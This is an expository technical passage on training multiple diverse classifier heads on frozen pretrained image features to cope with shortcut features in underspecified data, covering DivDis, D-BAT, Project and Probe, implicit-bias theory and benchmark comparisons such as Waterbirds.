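# Training Diverse Heads on Frozen Pretrained Representations

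## Training data that fits more than one rule, and networks with several heads

Training diverse heads on a frozen pretrained network is a technique for classification when the labeled examples fit more than one rule. Several small classifiers, the heads, are trained to agree on the labeled examples and disagree elsewhere, in the hope that one of them follows the rule the designers intended. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the problem with a training set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network can label all of these photographs correctly by recognizing either the animal or the ground. The two rules give different labels only for photographs such as one of a cow in the desert, and the training set has none.

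Data of this kind is *underspecified*, meaning several rules fit it equally well. A *hypothesis* is one such rule as a trained model computes it. Two hypotheses are distinct if their predictions differ on new inputs, so two networks with very different weights can still compute the same hypothesis. The ground under the animal is a *shortcut feature*: it predicts the label in training but not in general. Shortcuts are common in real datasets. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical classifiers that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality instead of signs of disease. Lee and colleagues mention a chest X-ray collection in which many patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated with a drain. A classifier that looks for drains does well on that collection but worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the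 diagnosis.

Most shortcuts fail on some training examples. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and a training method can give extra weight to the 5% that are counterexamples. *Complete correlation* is the harder case, where the shortcut predicts every training label, so there are no counterexamples. Lee and colleagues created this case by removing the counterexamples from Waterbirds. Ordinary training then reached 60.5% average accuracy but only 7.0% *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst, compared with 50% for guessing.

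The set of rules still in play has a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions a model could compute and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the average error of $f$ on data from the training distribution $p$. The near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_{p}(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Held-out data from the same source cannot narrow it down, since every member does well there too. Lee and colleagues make the set manageable by bringing in a collection of unlabeled inputs and treating two functions as the same if they give identical predictions on that collection. For one photograph each of a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand, training settles the first and the last. That leaves two open predictions and four possible patterns. The count doubles with each further ambiguous image,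 so no practical number of classifiers will cover the set, as Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. It therefore matters which members training reaches. A hypothesis is *expressible* if some setting of the trainable weights would compute it, and *found* if training with a given objective actually arrives at it.

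### Backbones, heads and ordinary ensembles

A modern image classifier consists of a backbone and a head. The *backbone* holds nearly all the weights and turns an input into a vector of features, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. The *head* is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. The backbone usually comes from *pretraining*, an earlier round of training on a much larger dataset for some other purpose. Someone with a few thousand bird photographs attaches a new head to the backbone, then trains either the whole network or only the head. A *frozen backbone* is one whose weights do not change while the heads are trained.

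An ensemble, the obvious first response to ambiguous data, trains several networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They share the training set, the loss, the architecture and a simplicity bias. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, describes this bias as a tendency of deep networks to favor less complex patterns, such as a background, over more intricate ones, such as the object, even when both are equally predictive. If grass is easier to detect than a cow, every member will therefore tend to rely on the grass.

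Lee and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three input dimensions, any of which a classifier could use. They measured how strongly each model's output correlated with each dimension. Independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three, while models trained to disagree spread out toward the individual dimensions. In this experiment, the members of an ordinary ensemble therefore all learned the same rule, though not the simplest one. The experiment was small, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calls plain ensembles "a surprisingly strong baseline" on shifted image data. Both findings can hold, because averaging cancels random errors even when all members follow the same rule.

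### Two disagreement objectives

The alternative is to train for diversity directly with a *disagreement objective*, a loss term that rewards heads or models for predicting differently on chosen inputs. These inputs, called the *disagreement data*, are usually unlabeled. Most later work follows the pattern of two methods from 2022.

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several heads $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and minimizes

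$$\sum_{i} C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_{i} R_i,$$

where the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms weigh against the first.

The first term, $C_i$, is the cross-entropy of head $i$, which is the negative log of the probability the head gives the correct label, averaged over the labeled data. Minimizing this term separately for each head keeps every head in the near-optimal set.

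The second term is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads on the disagreement data:

$$M_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) \,\|\, p(\hat y_i) \otimes p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Mutual information compares two tables of how often each pair of answers occurs (cow and cow, cow and camel, and so on). The first records the heads' answers on a batch of unlabeled photographs. The second shows what two unrelated heads with the same overall frequencies would produce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the gap between the tables. It is zero when one head's answer carries no information about the other's. For two evenly split classes, it peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when one answer determines the other, including when the heads always contradict each other. Lee and colleagues intended this, because a head that reverses another's answers still depends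 on the same feature.

A head that predicts "cow" for every unlabeled photograph is statistically independent of everything, so it makes the second term, mutual information, zero without having learned anything. The third term, $R_i = D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat y_i) \,\|\, p(y))$, discourages this by penalizing the distance between a head's overall mix of predictions and a preset mix, usually the label frequencies of the training set.

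Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which proceeds one model at a time. The first model $h_1$ trains in the ordinary way. The second then trains on the same labeled data with an added penalty, weighted by a constant $\alpha$, on each disagreement input $x$:

$$\mathcal{A}_x(h_1,h_2) = -\log\big(p_{1}(0)\,p_{2}(1) + p_{1}(1)\,p_{2}(0)\big).$$

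Here $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0 on that input, and likewise for the other terms. The bracket is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If both put 0.9 on camel, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead puts 0.9 on cow, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found it unstable and prone to losing the simplest hypothesis. They wanted to keep that hypothesis because it may be the right one.

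DivDis rewards heads for making independent predictions, while D-BAT rewards them for making opposite ones. D-BAT's penalty also works on small batches because it is a sum over single images, whereas the mutual information in DivDis depends on a whole batch of predictions.

The disagreement data need not come from the eventual test setting. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a network with several heads for satellite and aerial images that uses only its own training set. Each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the labels on the clean images, and the objective rewards them for spreading their predictions on the blurred ones. However, Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if a model can easily tell the disagreement data from the training data, it can flip its answers on the disagreement data without learning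 a second feature.

### What each loss favors on four photographs

Whether the second head is trained to be independent of the first or to oppose it affects which rule it learns. Suppose the first head classifies by the ground, so it answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The table uses the formulas above to score five candidates for the second head. "Opposed" is the number of photographs on which the second head contradicts the first, with a 50/50 answer counted as half. In the left pair of columns, the disagreement data is all four photographs. In the right pair, it is only the two mixed ones, the cow on sand and the camel on grass.

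| Rule of the second head | Mutual information, all four | Opposed, all four | Mutual information, two mixed | Opposed, two mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground again | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Animal | 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Camel if either cue suggests camel | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct on training photographs, 50/50 on mixed ones | 0.13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse of ground | 0.69 | 4 | 0.69 | 2 |

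With all four photographs, mutual information is lowest for the animal rule, which is the one we want. D-BAT's penalty is lowest for the reverse of the ground rule. That reversed rule gets both training photographs wrong, so the penalty conflicts with the cross-entropy, and the weight $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between them.

With only the mixed photographs, the result reverses. The animal rule now disagrees with the first head on every image, and D-BAT selects it because cross-entropy excludes the reversed ground rule. DivDis penalizes the animal rule as much as a copy of the first head, because always disagreeing with that head gives the same mutual information as always agreeing. The "either cue" rule has zero mutual information but outputs "camel" for both photographs, which the third term of the objective penalizes. A head that outputs 50/50 on both photographs incurs no penalty. On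 a larger set of mixed images, a rule that agrees with the ground half the time would do just as well.

Benoit and colleagues proved the same pattern for a version of the puzzle that uses points on a plane instead of photographs, and confirmed it with trained linear classifiers. They describe the disagreement data by its *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which the shortcut rule and the true rule give the same answer, so complete correlation is a ratio of 1. D-BAT recovers the true rule at a ratio of 0, where the cues always conflict, while the DivDis loss, applied one head after another, recovers it at 0.5, where the cues are unrelated.

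This largely settles an argument between the two original papers. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" after it produced a useless diagonal boundary in their rerun of Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional toy problem. But they drew their unlabeled points only from the two regions where the cues conflict, while the original experiment drew from all four, so each loss was right for its own data. In practice, the ratio is hard to know in advance because the disagreement data has no labels.

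Whichever loss is used to train the heads, someone still has to choose one of them, for example by labeling a few of the images on which the heads disagree most. Many published results instead rely on *oracle selection*, which uses the test labels to pick the best head and reports that head's score.

### Separate networks, shared backbones and frozen backbones

As published, DivDis and D-BAT differ in their loss, their order of training and how much their members share. When comparing them, it is easy to credit the loss for a result that the architecture caused.

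D-BAT gives each hypothesis its own backbone and head, and Pagliardini and colleagues stress that the backbones are not shared. The compute required therefore grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses. The separate networks can still start from pretrained weights.

In DivDis, the heads share one backbone and differ only in the last layer. The training algorithm that Lee and colleagues published updates all the network's parameters using the gradient of the full objective, including the disagreement terms, so these terms can also change the backbone's features. If the current features describe only the ground, training can still build a feature for the animal that lets the heads disagree. A training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one, because both a labeled and an unlabeled batch pass through the backbone, and extra heads add little. DivDis often serves as the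 standard example of diverse heads, but its results are only indirect evidence about frozen backbones because its own backbone is trained.

When heads share a frozen backbone, training changes only the heads, or the heads plus low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable corrections to the frozen weights. Pagliardini and colleagues say that an earlier method by Damien Teney and co-workers, which pushes heads to respond to different directions in feature space, uses this kind of "shared and fixed encoder". They object that if pretraining discarded a feature, that feature "is effectively lost". Freezing the backbone therefore shrinks the set of expressible hypotheses before any disagreement objective is applied. If the frozen features of a cow and camel classifier contain no information about the animal, neither independence nor opposition will produce a head that recognizes cows.

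## What a head can and cannot compute on fixed features

A missing animal feature is an extreme case of what freezing a backbone rules out. The general case needs only a little algebra, because a linear head on frozen features is among the simplest models in use. Write $\phi(x)$ for the $D$ features that the backbone computes for an input $x$. For two classes, the head then computes one score,

$$s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_j\,\phi_j(x),$$

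and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Training can change only the $D$ weights in $w$. (Most heads also add a constant to the score, which amounts to one extra feature that equals 1 for every input.)

### Where two heads can disagree

If two heads, $w$ and $w'$, give the same score to every training example, their difference $v = w' - w$ satisfies $v \cdot \phi(x_i) = 0$ for every training input $x_i$. On a new input $x$, their scores differ by $v \cdot \phi(x)$. This is zero whenever $\phi(x)$ is a weighted sum of training feature vectors, so the heads can disagree only on inputs whose features lie outside the span of the training features.

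The number of dimensions available to $v$ depends on the size of the training set. With 200 photographs and 1,024 features, the training features span at most 200 dimensions, and $v$ can point anywhere in the remaining 824 or more. Several thousand photographs may span all 1,024 dimensions, in which case $v$ must be zero and the two heads are identical.

Data is underspecified if different heads fit its labels, even if their scores differ. Let $y_i$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $z_i = y_i\,\phi(x_i)$, the feature vector with its sign flipped for camels. A head fits all the labels if $w \cdot z_i > 0$ for every $i$. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that such a head exists with high probability when features far outnumber examples. If one such head exists, so do many others, however many training examples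 there are, because a small enough change to its weights in any direction leaves every inequality true.

These heads can disagree on more inputs, and it is possible to say exactly which. Suppose the features of a new photograph are a sum of the training vectors with nonnegative coefficients,

$$\phi(x) = \sum_i c_i z_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0,$$

with at least one $c_i$ above zero. Then $w \cdot \phi(x)$ is a sum of nonnegative terms, at least one of them positive, and every head that fits the labels answers "cow". If $-\phi(x)$ has this form, they all answer "camel". On every other photograph, some pair of fitting heads disagrees. The reason is Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If $\phi(x)$ does not have the form above, the lemma guarantees a $w$ with $w \cdot z_i \ge 0$ for all $i$ and $w \cdot \phi(x) < 0$. Adding a tiny multiple of any fitting head makes the first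 set of inequalities strict, which gives a fitting head that answers "camel". The same argument applied to $-\phi(x)$ gives one that answers "cow".

The two-dimensional toy problem of Lee and colleagues illustrates the result. One class fills the upper left quadrant of a square and the other fills the lower right. Sums of the $z_i$ cover the lower right quadrant and their negatives cover the upper left, so heads that fit the labels can disagree only in the other two quadrants. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads with their disagreement objective, the boundary lines spread over the full range of lines that fit the labels. That range is a quarter turn, so 20 heads can cover it with about one line every 4.5 degrees, but such coverage is not feasible with 1,024 features.

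### An example with two features

Suppose the backbone gives two numbers for each photograph, (animal, background). The first is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel. The second is $+3$ for grass and $-3$ for sand, so the background feature is three times as large. The training set has a cow on grass, $(1, 3)$, and a camel on sand, $(-1, -3)$. The table lists some heads that give the cow on grass a score of exactly 1 and the camel on sand a score of $-1$. Their weight vectors differ only by multiples of $(3, -1)$, which is orthogonal to both training vectors. The norm is the length of the weight vector.

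| Weights (animal, background) | Norm | Score, cow on grass | Score, cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.33) | 0.33 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 1 | −0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.17) | 0.53 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.6, −0.2) | 1.61 | 1 | 2.2 |

All five heads classify the training set perfectly. The one with the smallest norm is $(0.1, 0.3)$, which is the vector $(1, 3)$ divided by its squared length, 10. It classifies a cow on sand as a camel because it follows the background. The head $(1, 0)$ uses only the animal and classifies the cow on sand correctly, but its norm is about three times as large. Every head on this list that classifies the cow on sand correctly has a norm above 0.53.

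Both features predict the training labels perfectly, so the background feature outweighs the other here only because its values are larger. Dividing the background feature by 3 would make the smallest head $(0.5, 0.5)$, which scores a cow on sand at zero. Pretraining sets the scale of the features before anyone chooses a loss for the heads.

In practice, a feature that the backbone encodes at a very small scale can also be little different from one that it lacks. If the animal registered as $\pm 0.01$ instead of $\pm 1$, some head would still classify the cow on sand correctly, but it would need a norm above 50, compared with 0.33 for the smallest head that fits the training data. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to find it.

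Now suppose every cow in the training set wears an ear tag and no camel does, so that "a tag means a cow" also fits the training data. A full description of a photograph is then (animal, background, tag). A cow on sand with a tag is $(1, -3, 1)$, and the same cow without one is $(1, -3, -1)$. If the backbone does not encode tags, it outputs $\phi(x) = (1, -3)$ for both, and the score is $w_1 - 3w_2$ for both, whatever the weights are. The tag rule gives the two photographs different labels, so no head can compute it.

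If two inputs have the same features $\phi(x)$, any head computed from those features gives them the same output, however elaborate the head is. This limit would not show up in training, since every head could still reach 100% training accuracy and the heads could still disagree about cows on sand.

A linear head also cannot compute some rules that the features do encode. Whether the animal matches its usual background depends on the product of the two features, and no weighted sum of them separates the matching photographs from the mixed ones. A head with a hidden layer could learn that rule. A larger head can therefore express more hypotheses, but only by combining features the backbone already provides.

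### Why random seeds give so little

The simplest way to get several heads is to train the same head from several random starting points. With a frozen backbone this does almost nothing. The usual loss for a linear head is logistic regression, the two-class version of cross-entropy, with a penalty on large weights:

$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot z_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2 .$$

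This loss is strictly convex for any $\lambda > 0$, so it has exactly one minimum, and training to convergence reaches the same head from every seed. In the example, that head is a multiple of $(1, 3)$ for every $\lambda$, so every seed learns the background rule. A component along $(3, -1)$ would increase the penalty without changing any training score.

Without the penalty, the loss has no lowest point when some head fits all the labels. Doubling the weights of such a head doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) sets out this case for a linear model on fixed features. The predicted class depends only on the direction of $w$, so the question is which direction training settles on. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for a small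 enough step size, and from any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w \cdot z_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the *maximum-margin* head, the smallest head that scores every training example at 1 or more on the correct side. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the $\hat w$ term eventually dominates. This happens because an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Late in training, only the examples closest to the boundary still have much effect on the weights, and those examples define the maximum-margin head. In the example, $\hat w$ is $(0.1, 0.3)$ and the head again follows the background.

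Soudry and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to the last layer of a deep network if the layer's inputs are fixed. Freezing the backbone fixes those inputs. Soudry and colleagues also proved a version for more than two classes.

The theorem describes the limit, which training approaches slowly. The gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. In the meantime, the weights still depend on the seed. Each gradient step adds a combination of training feature vectors to the weights, so any part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to all of them never changes.

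Suppose a random seed starts the example head at $(0.9, -0.3)$, which happens to classify by the animal. Training leaves that part unchanged and adds multiples of $(1, 3)$. Once the head gives the correct training labels a probability of about 90%, the added part outweighs the original, and the head classifies a cow on sand as a camel. A large random start or a short training run can therefore produce heads that differ. But they differ in random directions in feature space with no tie to any meaningful property, and a weight penalty or starting at zero removes these differences.

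Changing the optimizer can change the head without changing the rule it computes. Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient, did not reach the maximum-margin head in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, even after two million passes over the data. In the cow example, the gradient for the background weight is always three times the gradient for the animal weight, and Adam cancels that factor. Starting from zero, it would move along $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 3)$. The resulting head scores a cow on sand at $1 - 3 = -2$, so it computes the same rule as the $(1, 3)$ head.

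When a whole network is trained, the loss is not convex, so different seeds can end at different solutions. Even then, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) caution in *Predicting is not Understanding* that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models. With frozen features, the problem is convex, so different starting weights will almost certainly not produce significantly different heads.

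### Changing the loss, the data or the allowed directions

Diverse heads on frozen features therefore need more than a new seed. One option is a disagreement objective. In the example, if the first head is a large multiple of $(0.1, 0.3)$, it is nearly certain that the cow on sand is a camel. The D-BAT penalty for a second head on that photograph then reduces to $-\log p_2(\text{cow})$, the ordinary cross-entropy for a photograph labeled "cow". The second head in effect trains on four labeled photographs, $\pm(1, 3)$ and $\pm(1, -3)$, and the maximum-margin head for those four is $(1, 0)$, the animal rule.

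The unlabeled photographs changed which hypothesis training finds, but not which hypotheses a head can express. This relies on all of the photographs being mixed ones.

If the first head is fixed and certain, this second problem is convex too, so different seeds would again give the same second head. When heads train jointly, as in DivDis, the loss is no longer convex. Swapping two different heads gives an equally good solution, but halfway between the two solutions the heads are identical, which the disagreement term is meant to penalize. A convex loss cannot have a higher point between two minima. The seed can then determine which head learns which function. In the toy experiment by Lee and colleagues, two heads first learned nearly the same boundary as ordinary training, then separated after about 100 iterations, when the disagreement term began to fall.

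Another option is to change the loss on the labeled data. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes shortcut learning to a preference for large margins. In a linear task, this preference produces models that depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, even though the stable feature alone determines the label. The paper proposes losses that favor equal margins on all examples.

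A small change to the cow example shows why this can work. Suppose two training photographs show cows on grass, with fainter grass in one, so their features are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$. The maximum-margin head is $(0.2, 0.4)$, which scores them at 1 and 1.8 and still classifies a cow on sand as a camel. Requiring equal scores on both photographs forces the background weight to zero, which leaves $(1, 0)$. However, if the animal feature varied and the background did not, the same preference for equal scores would select the background rule. The remedy therefore assumes that the intended feature varies less than the background.

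*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports shortcut learning in networks trained with squared error, a loss that does not push margins upward, and concludes that the preference for large margins is not its only cause.

### Project and Probe

A more direct approach is to forbid the heads from pointing the same way. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, apply this to frozen features in two steps. The first step, "project", uses the large labeled training set. It fits one direction $\Pi_1$ that predicts the labels as well as possible, then a second direction $\Pi_2$ that does the same while staying orthogonal to the first, and so on up to $d$ directions:

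$$\Pi_i = \arg\min_{\Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\Pi \cdot \phi(x),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to } \Pi \perp \Pi_j \text{ for all } j < i.$$

In practice, Chen and colleagues alternate between taking a gradient step and restoring orthogonality with a standard matrix factorization. The second step, "probe", trains a small linear classifier on the $d$ projected values, using a few labeled examples from the new setting. The method searches for the best mixture of the directions, whereas DivDis picks one head from a set.

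The cow example shows why orthogonal directions are better treated as components to mix than as finished hypotheses. The first direction is $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$, which follows the background, and the second has to be $(3, -1)/\sqrt{10}$ or its negative. The second scores both training photographs at zero, so it can't classify them, and their labels don't determine its sign. Neither direction is the animal rule $(1, 0)$, but about 0.32 times the first plus 0.95 times the second is. One labeled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to show that the second direction should count.

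Chen and colleagues bound the extra error of the final classifier, compared with the best linear head for the new setting, by a sum of two terms. Up to constants, the bound is

$$\big\|(I - \mathbf{\Pi}_d)\,w_T^*\big\| + \frac{\sqrt{d} + B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $w_T^*$ is that best head, $\mathbf{\Pi}_d$ is the projection onto the $d$ directions, $M$ is the number of labeled examples from the new setting, $B$ is a limit on the size of the loss, and the bound holds with probability $1 - \delta$. The first term measures how much of the best head lies outside the retained directions, and it falls as $d$ grows. The second is the error from estimating $d$ weights from few labels, and it rises with $d$. Going from 1,024 directions to 4 cuts its $\sqrt{d}$ part by a factor of 16.

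Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, followed this pattern. A single direction worked best when the test data kept the training shortcut, while more directions worked better on test data from the minority groups, where the shortcut fails.

With very few labels, the method also beat retraining the whole last layer. On Living17, an image benchmark whose test classes contain unfamiliar subtypes, it reached 91.2% accuracy with one labeled image per class, against 87.1% for retraining. With five images per class, the gap shrank to 99.2% against 98.8%, and random directions did as well as the fitted ones. Chen and colleagues chose hyperparameters such as the learning rate on separate labeled data from the new setting, both for their method and for its rivals. The comparison is therefore fair, but the true number of labels is higher than one per class.

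Orthogonal weights do not guarantee different hypotheses. Suppose the backbone records the background twice, so that a cow on grass is $(1, 3, 3)$ and a cow on sand is $(1, -3, -3)$. The heads $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ are orthogonal, yet they agree on every photograph. Teney and colleagues describe a related failure in networks trained to respond to different directions in the input. Natural images occupy a thin region of the input space, and two models can satisfy the constraint by differing only in directions that leave this region, so that they make identical predictions on every natural image.

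To fix this, they learn the shape of that region from unlabeled images and penalize models that are sensitive to anything outside it. Comparing predictions on new inputs is therefore the way to check whether heads on frozen features represent distinct hypotheses, since the angle between their weight vectors can be misleading.

### What the heads cost

A frozen backbone's output for a given image never changes, so the backbone can process each image once and head training can read the stored features. Storing 1,024 features for each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images takes about 20 megabytes at four bytes per number. After storing the features, Chen and colleagues completed nearly 30,000 training runs within 24 hours on four ordinary processors, with no graphics cards.

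DivDis as published does not get this saving, because it trains its backbone, and each step takes about twice the computation of a normal one. With frozen features, the unlabeled images also need only one pass through the backbone, and the doubling applies only to the tiny computation in the heads. However, training with random crops or blurs requires a stored copy of the features for each variant, and any change to the backbone's weights makes the stored features out of date.

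Adding heads takes little compute, but comparing them takes more. A disagreement objective over all pairs of $M$ heads has $M(M-1)/2$ terms, which is 10 for 5 heads, 190 for 20 and 4,950 for 100. To avoid computing them all, *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) compares one randomly chosen pair per batch when training ImageNet ensembles on a frozen backbone.

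The memory needed to compute the mutual information in DivDis also grows with the square of the number of classes, because the calculation uses a table of every pair of answers two heads can give. Lee and colleagues' published code builds this table for each image before averaging, which takes 16 numbers per image for two heads and two classes, but 25 million, or about 100 megabytes, for five heads and 1,000 classes. The D-BAT penalty needs only a few numbers per pair of heads.

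More heads also require more labels when the time comes to choose one, though not many more. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$m = \frac{2\,(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For a gap of 20 percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives about 219 labels for 2 heads and 334 for 20. Labeling the images on which the heads disagree most is far cheaper, and in one of their experiments with two heads a single label was enough.

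## Several heads against separately trained networks: the image-classification evidence

Extra heads on a frozen backbone take little compute to train. They may also reach distinct hypotheses more easily than separately trained networks do. One argument is that a large network can satisfy a disagreement loss by memorizing the unlabeled images instead of learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues give this as one reason their larger networks needed a smaller weight $\alpha$ on disagreement. Their values ranged from 1 down to one millionth, which they used for a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) trained on tumor images. A linear head on frozen features has far fewer weights to memorize with. However, a frozen backbone may lack the feature that the intended rule needs.

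Most of the evidence comes from four methods. DivDis and D-BAT reward disagreement on unlabeled images. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used no unlabeled images. Their gradient penalty measures how each classifier's top score changes when its input changes slightly, and it penalizes pairs of classifiers whose scores respond in the same direction. Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), the method of Rubinstein and colleagues, applies D-BAT's penalty to hard training images. The experiments also differ in which weights they trained:

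| Experiment | Members | Weights trained | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, Waterbirds | Heads on one backbone | Backbone and heads | Not reported |
| D-BAT, digit-and-vehicle images | Separate small networks | All | Random |
| D-BAT, Waterbirds and tumor images | Separate ResNet-50s | All | Unclear |
| Gradient penalty, four-picture collages | Separate small networks | All | Random |
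| Gradient penalty, photographs of activities | Small heads on a ResNet-50 | Heads only | Pretrained backbone |
| SED, ImageNet | Copies of a network's last two layers | Last two layers | Pretrained backbone |

The third row is unclear. The published D-BAT algorithm starts the second model from random weights, but Pagliardini and colleagues do not say whether this applies to the ResNet-50 backbones. None of these experiments trained both separate copies of a pretrained network and heads on one frozen copy with the same objective and data.

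### DivDis on fully correlated data

The results that look most favorable to shared backbones come from Lee and colleagues. Their 20 linear heads spread well over the two-dimensional toy problem, but the heads took the two raw coordinates as input, with no backbone, and both coordinates were equally easy to use. The experiment therefore shows that the objective can spread heads out when the input already contains the features needed to do so.

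Waterbirds is a harder test with its counterexamples removed. Lee and colleagues trained two heads to disagree, then chose between them using 16 labels on the images where the heads disagreed most. The chosen head reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained networks and 33.4% for their own version of the gradient penalty. Applying the selection step to the independent networks raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, so selection does not explain the gap.

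The ensemble's 34.8% is odd, though. Ordinary training reached 7.0% on the same task in another of their comparisons, and combining two networks that both follow the background should help little, because they should fail on the same birds. Lee and colleagues may have trained the two baselines differently. The gap to 82.4% is too large for this to matter much, but the ensemble's exact score may not be reliable.

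DivDis also had information that the independent networks lacked. Its disagreement data was the Waterbirds validation set, in which half the birds of each type appear on the wrong background, giving the spurious ratio of 0.5 that suits the DivDis loss. The independent networks were trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, labeled or not.

The advantage held on most of the other fully correlated datasets that Lee and colleagues built. On a set of celebrity faces where wearing lipstick perfectly predicted whether the mouth was open, DivDis reached 85.6% worst-group accuracy, against 57.0% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words predict that the sentences contradict each other, the scores were 71.5% and 22.8%. But when high cheekbones predicted wavy hair, DivDis scored 67.1%, below both ordinary training at 71.9% and Group DRO,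 a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, at 83.7%. So a pair of heads with a suitable objective can still miss the intended rule, even on the fully correlated data the method was designed for.

The gain was much smaller on a naturally occurring shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on the chest X-rays in which drains predict a collapsed lung. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it. Among patients without a drain, the chosen head had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.717 for ordinary training. To build the disagreement data, they sampled X-rays so that drains appeared in half of them, which requires knowing about the shortcut in advance.

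### The experiment that would isolate sharing

Unlike an independent ensemble, DivDis has heads that share a backbone and are trained to disagree. The Waterbirds comparison changes both factors at once, as this table of worst-group accuracy shows.

| | Members trained on the labels only | Members trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 34.8% | No result |
| Heads on one backbone | No result | 82.4% |

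All of the improvement could come from the disagreement objective. Testing this would require results for the other two cells, with the same starting weights, disagreement images, loss, number of members and selection labels in every cell.

The lower left cell is fairly predictable for a frozen backbone, since two linear heads trained on the same labels should do about as badly as one. The upper right cell is the important one. If separate networks trained with the DivDis loss also reached about 82%, sharing a backbone would only save computation. If they reached 60%, sharing would have helped training find a rule that separate networks tend to miss.

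A full version needs a third row, since a shared backbone can be either trained or frozen. "Easier" also needs a definition. It could reasonably be measured by, for example, how often runs with different random seeds find the intended rule, how many members that takes, or how much computation it takes. A frozen backbone could easily need less computation but find the intended rule less often.

Lee and colleagues came closest to this design in an appendix, on a problem that Teney and colleagues had built. Each image is a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object photograph. All four pictures predict the label in training, but only one does in each of the four test sets. A model that reads only the digit scores nearly 100% on one test set and 50% on the other three, averaging about 62.5%. The table uses oracle selection, averaging the best member's score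 on each of the four test sets.

| | Random seeds only | Gradient penalty | DivDis loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 62.7% (32 networks) | 72.9% (16 networks) | No result |
| Heads on one trained backbone | No result | 62.8% (16 heads) | 73.5% (4 heads) |

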